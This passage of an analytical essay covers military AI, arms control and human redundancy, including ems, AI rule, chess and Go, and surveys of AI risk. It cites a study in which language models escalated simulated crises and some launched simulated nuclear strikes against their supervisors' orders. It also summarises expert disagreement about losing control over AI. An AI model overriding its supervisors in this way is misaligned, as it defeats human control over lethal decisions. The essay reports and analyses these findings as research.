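Geography slows change too. A small attack drone that can fly 20 kilometres is formidable in a trench war but can't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An invader would still need ships, which take years to build. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that the fighting in Ukraine was more like earlier wars than claims of a revolution suggested, because soldiers adapted to new weapons by digging in and spreading out. Drones have since come to cause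 most of the casualties, but the front has continued to move slowly.

These arguments are strong for the next few years. They are weaker against AI that could design weapons, run factories and plan how an army should reorganise, because they rely heavily on slow human adoption. Even so, new factories need machines, materials and electricity, so a country that started with more industry would have a large advantage.

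### Fear of being slower

A commander may prefer to have people check an AI's decisions and still give up the checks for fear that an enemy has done so. Suppose each of two rivals scores the possible outcomes as follows:

| What the two sides do | Score for a side that keeps human checks | Score for a side that drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human checks | 3 | – |
| Only one side keeps them | 1 | 4 |
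| Both drop them | – | 2 |

Each side does better by dropping the checks, whatever the other does. A side that drops them scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps them, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival drops them too. Both therefore drop them and score 2, although both could have scored 3 by keeping them.

But speed also makes accidents more likely, and an accidental war is bad for the faster side too. If this risk lowers the score for dropping the checks alone from 4 to 2.5, each side would rather keep them as long as the other does. A commander who thinks the rival will keep them with probability p expects a score of 1 + 2p from keeping them and 2 + 0.5p from dropping them, so keeping them is better when p is above two-thirds. These rivals therefore need confidence in each other rather than the enforceable agreement that the rivals in the table need.

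Some military decisions probably have to be made too quickly for a human check, while others don't. A ship's defence against incoming missiles may have only seconds to react, so waiting for a human can mean losing the ship. Choosing which building to bomb tomorrow is seldom as urgent, and the pressure there comes more from wanting to hit as many targets as possible. Commanders also have reason to be cautious because language models readily escalated simulated crises in the experiments described earlier. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study in which some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders.

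### Limits that rivals can check

Arms control has worked best when inspectors had something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite two Soviet missiles that looked alike, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors used a device that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

Inspectors have no such device for AI. A drone that waits for human approval in peacetime can attack without it after a software update, and researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to convince a suspicious rival. Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023: private companies lead AI development, digital systems are easier to hide than nuclear plants, and AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

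They conclude that it may be too early for treaties that limit military AI. For now they favour confidence-building measures, in which governments tell one another about their systems and how they test them. These measures could be enough for rivals who want to keep human checks but don't trust each other, though they would do little about a government that expects to gain by cheating. This is also not a good time for arms control in general. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

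Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. To keep deterrence stable, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

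Fujimoto and Benz call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI a prominent example of AI arms control, but the label fits loosely because the threat can operate without any agreement. Under nuclear deterrence, a state can retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur must act before a rival's AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. That requires knowing how close the rival is, and a mistake could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. RAND researchers raised similar doubts in 2025 about whether states would know when to strike and whether sabotage would work.

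Inspectors could more easily count chips and data centres, which are large and expensive and come from few suppliers. Limits on this hardware would slow the development of the most advanced AI but wouldn't restrict a small model that runs on a drone.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is keeping this promise. But it is relatively easy to keep, because a country whose submarines would survive an attack can let a person take hours to decide how to respond. If AI could find those submarines, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, leaders would have to launch quickly or risk losing their weapons, and the promise would become much harder to keep.

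## What losing these roles would mean: philosophy, surveys, chess and Go

Keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons is a precaution against disaster. But even if machines could run armies, markets and governments safely, many people would still mind losing those roles, for three reasons. Humanity's successors might not be human, their lives might have no value, or the people who remained might be unable to live well once nobody needed them. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, emulated minds could be fully human but miserable, while the people living alongside them flourished.

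### What competition might remove

People joke, dance, make art and fall in love, presumably because such habits helped their ancestors to have children. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that nothing guarantees these habits will remain an advantage. If employers can copy minds, they may copy only the best workers, until almost everyone alive does repetitive work without a break. Or minds may save effort by handing over their thinking to specialised programs, first arithmetic, then speech, then decisions about their own lives. They may then have no conscious experience left, even while the economy keeps growing.

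A small handicap would be enough to make playful ems a small minority. Suppose two groups of ems start out equal. One doubles every month, while the other spends time on play and grows only 90% as fast. After 60 months the first group has doubled 60 times and the second 54 times, so only one em in 65 is playful. Their number has still grown, and they are in danger only if the others can take the resources they live on. At the 3% annual growth of a rich country today, the same shift would take about 1,400 years.

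Play might also survive by being useful. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it shows peahens that its owner is healthy, and human wit and art may have spread because they sent similar signals. Bostrom doubts that such displays will last, because advanced minds could find ways to judge one another that take less effort. Hanson expects competition to favour minds that rest when rest makes them more productive, but this would protect only the leisure that raises productivity.

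A single country could protect play by law, but it would gradually lose influence to countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, could reliably control where evolution leads. A singleton could be a democratic world government. Secure property rights would also give play some protection, since owners of land or energy could spend their income on whatever they like, but someone would have to enforce those rights everywhere.

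Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that all such efforts will fail. It compares people to viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman moved from dish to dish in 1967, each dish stocked with the materials the RNA needed to copy itself. Shorter strands copied faster, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. The comparison exaggerates, because Spiegelman did everything for the RNA except the copying. Members of an economy have to do a great deal besides reproduce, so they can't shed nearly as much.

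### Would ems be our descendants?

Hanson thinks ems would be recognisably human. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that they would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" evolution gave people, including some that no longer served a purpose. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him comparing people who reject such a future to parents who disown a child. Foragers despised farmers, and farmers despised industrial life, yet most people today are glad that neither got their way. Hanson asks critics to study how ems would live before rejecting them, and admits that some critics might still be right to reject them.

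Hanson and Bostrom may both be correct, because Hanson describes the first ems, whose era lasts only a year or two, while Bostrom asks what selection would do if it went on indefinitely.

Hanson also thinks poor ems could have good lives. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he says they would feel no hunger, cold or pain unless they wanted to, and their virtual surroundings could look luxurious. Another participant replies that ems who ignored their surroundings and concentrated on work would outcompete the rest. In his book, Hanson adds that wages near subsistence have been normal for almost every animal and most humans who ever lived. Caplan answers on Econlib that no parent would be comforted to hear this about their own child.

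On his website for the book, Hanson writes that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". That is probably true in his scenario, but largely because minds that disliked the life would leave few copies. Readers who think a good life is one that feels good can take this contentment as evidence that ems live well, but it will be less convincing to those who think people should also have some choice about what they want.

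Another objection is that a copy isn't the person. If a scan left the original brain intact, there would be two minds, and destroying the original afterwards would surely kill somebody. A scan that destroys the brain as it reads it produces the same result in one step. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that strict identity matters less than people think, and that having a successor with the same memories and character may be about as good as surviving. This dispute is crucial for anyone deciding whether to be scanned, but it matters much less for whether ems are our descendants, since children aren't the same people as their parents either.

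The value of ems' lives depends more on whether they feel anything. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* treats this question as a key reason for caution. In his 1994 paper, Hanson observes that an em would act like the original, and therefore as if it felt, so many people would believe that it did, but this doesn't show whether they would be right.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about when AI of any kind would have subjective experience. The researchers' median estimates were a 1% chance that such AI existed in 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's forecasts did not differ significantly, which suggests that knowing how AI works doesn't help much with this question.

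Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which people never build AI and eventually die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches the em era, and 4.9 to one that reaches it but loses all biological humans a year later. Reaching the em era therefore adds 3 points, 30 times the 0.1 added by the survival of biological humans after it. Caplan was appalled, and said even an infinite population of ems wouldn't make up for human extinction. Hanson replied that a drop of 0.1 is a huge harm if the whole future is worth a huge amount, and that it is bizarre to value only minds made of particular atoms.

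A person can agree with Hanson about atoms and still side with Caplan. Most parents would not accept their child's death so that two happier children could be born elsewhere, even though all three are human. The disagreement is largely about whether people may give extra weight to those who already exist and to whom they are attached.

### A life in which nothing needs doing

Biological humans might survive and own enough to live on, but have nothing useful to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's review of the book (2024), Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In the milder degree, machines do all the jobs, and people need to learn how to enjoy leisure. In the deeper degree, even self-improvement is pointless, because tiny robots could keep people fit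 while they slept and an AI could write new skills directly into their brains.

Bostrom is fairly optimistic about life without these roles. He thinks pleasure, beauty and friendship would remain, and AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He admits that on one leading theory, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, such lives would lack something essential to meaning, because nothing people did would add value to the world. He replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh lost meaning against added pleasure, so readers can't tell whether the exchange is worth it.

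John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, Danaher says that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. But he thinks machines also threaten the rest of life, because they take over achievements, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand. According to the Dublin Review of Books' *What are we going to do?* (2019), Danaher rejects merging with machines to keep up, because it would leave people dependent on technology and still working. He prefers a "virtual utopia", where people devote themselves to games and crafts whose goals matter only to those taking part.

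Both philosophers therefore rely heavily on games, but Scott Alexander is doubtful in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift after two years of ideal training, few people would compete or watch. Some artificial purposes also look like tricks. Someone could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to somebody, but the friend might reasonably find the promise silly.

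Alexander also notes that Bostrom says little about politics, which might be a better source of purpose. Even without scarcity, people would have to decide whether to allow mountain climbing in places where no machine will rescue the climbers. An AI could predict the consequences of each rule, but the right answer would depend partly on which consequences people wanted to live with.

### Being ruled well

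Some philosophers think that losing a share in such decisions would be degrading even if the machines made them kindly. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, as even a kind owner can with a pet, whether or not it ever happens. People can be free under a government only if they can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, and a superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any such attempt.

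Sparrow says that even an AI that would never want to harm people isn't enough, because people would still depend on what it wanted. The AI would have to be incapable of acting against them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and adds that making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

That standard is very strict. Several countries have a neighbour that could conquer them within a week, and their citizens aren't slaves, though they may well be careful about what they say. It seems better to treat domination as a matter of degree, which depends on how easily people could resist or replace whoever has power over them. On that view, Sparrow's argument supports keeping the ability to dismiss an AI, even one that has governed well for decades. The argument applies equally to a few people who control AI that everyone else depends on.

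In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman asks which arguments for democracy would still hold if an AI governed better than people do. If democracy is valuable only for its results, handing power to the AI would be a duty. If it is valuable because it treats citizens as equals, an AI ruler might be acceptable, since no citizen would have more power than another. The strongest remaining argument is that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making. Lechterman concedes that many might accept that alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

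Others put more weight on taking part. Tasioulas treats individual and collective participation as central to human well-being. The philosopher Sean Donahue argues, in a paper that Stone summarises, that rule by AI would deny peoples the chance of collective moral achievement. On this view, a country that abolishes slavery after decades of debate has achieved something, but it would only have benefited if an AI had abolished slavery overnight. The enslaved would surely still choose the AI, because it would free them sooner.

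Losing the vote could matter to citizens even though one vote among 50 million hardly ever decides anything. A vote's value may lie in having the same standing as everyone else, which nobody can have alone. This may also be why a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo, which Lechterman discusses, is only a partial solution. Under it, each citizen would train a personal AI to negotiate laws with everyone else's AIs. Influence would stay equal, but citizens would lose the public debates in which they often discover what they think.

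### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go players have already experienced redundancy on a small scale. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade no human could expect to win a match against a good program. People kept playing, and machines clearly haven't ruined the game. Chess.com, the largest chess website, reached 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts must be idle, and machines may not have caused the growth, since the site gained a great deal from the pandemic and from *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television drama about a chess player.

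Spectators also prefer to watch people. Programs play far better, but their championships attract a tiny fraction of the audience that human championships do.

Go offers better evidence about the quality of human play. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a program stronger than any person to estimate how good each move was. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novelties.

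Some of this improvement is imitation. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found the largest gains early in the game, where players can most easily memorise what a program would do. Memorisation is a worse problem in chess. Every game at the normal time limit in the 2018 world championship match was a draw, and some leading players now promote a version that shuffles the starting position to make memorised openings useless.

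Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". AI may not have been his only reason, since he was in a long dispute with the professional association. But in 2024 he told *The New York Times* that losing to AI had stopped him enjoying the game. Most other professionals carried on. Someone who has organised a whole life around being the best may lose nearly everything when a machine takes that place, though amateurs who were never going to be the best lose little.

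Go has not boomed as chess has. In Japan, the number of players fell from more than 10 million in the early 1980s to under three million by 2015, according to leisure surveys. That decline came before AlphaGo, so losing to machines can't have caused it.

The machines can also still be beaten sometimes. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness in its play. This supports the suspicion that determined opponents can find faults in a machine that looks far superior, although Pelrine needed another program to find this one.

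Humans still compete at the top of chess and Go mainly because the rules exclude machines. Organisers search players for phones, and players accept this because the games are meant to test human ability. Correspondence chess allows computers, and nearly all its top-level games end in draws, with the players' own judgement adding little. War and trade are more like correspondence chess, because no referee can bar an army from using computers, and steel buyers rarely care whether a person or a machine set the price.

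Politics is somewhere in between, because the law already reserves voting, jury service and elected office for people. A country could keep enforcing those rules, much as a chess federation does, but it might lose speed or efficiency, while a chess federation loses nothing by keeping computers out. Most chess players also have jobs, incomes and votes, so their enjoyment of the game shows that people can love an activity that machines do better, but not that a whole society could live on such activities.

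### What people fear and what they would accept

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. The question is about daily life in general, so the answers don't distinguish worry about fake videos from worry about extinction.

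People can worry about AI and still want it in parliament. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI with access to their data. The idea was supported by 51% of respondents in Europe, over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in the United Kingdom. With about 250 people per country, each national figure could easily be off by six points. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few respondents had used anything like the system they were judging, and some were probably expressing their opinion of politicians rather than of AI.

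Such answers are good evidence of what voters might tolerate, which matters because laws depend on it. But they are weak evidence of whether people could live well under AI rule, since people often misjudge how they will feel about a change they have never experienced. Majority approval also doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, because voters who hand over power irrevocably bind those who voted against it and everyone born later.

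Experts disagree widely about the danger. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question with a mean of 50.5%. People who attend such an event are more likely to be worried already, and AI had improved a great deal since the 2023 survey.

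Wording affects experts' answers too. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI, the median estimate rose to 10%, although a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Forecasts of AI progress were even less consistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the same experts gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

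The question about extinction also includes severe disempowerment, which is a very different outcome for this subject. Someone who expects people to live comfortably with no influence might or might not count that as severe disempowerment, so the 5% doesn't show how many experts expect it. And AI researchers' expertise in AI gives them no special knowledge of how parliaments or armies would respond to it.

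*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an international report on expert views about loss of control over AI. Experts broadly agreed that systems at the time weren't capable enough to cause it, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. Averaging these views would hide the most useful finding, that informed people reached opposite conclusions from similar evidence.

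Experts disagreed widely even on a question that will have a clear answer. A 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.
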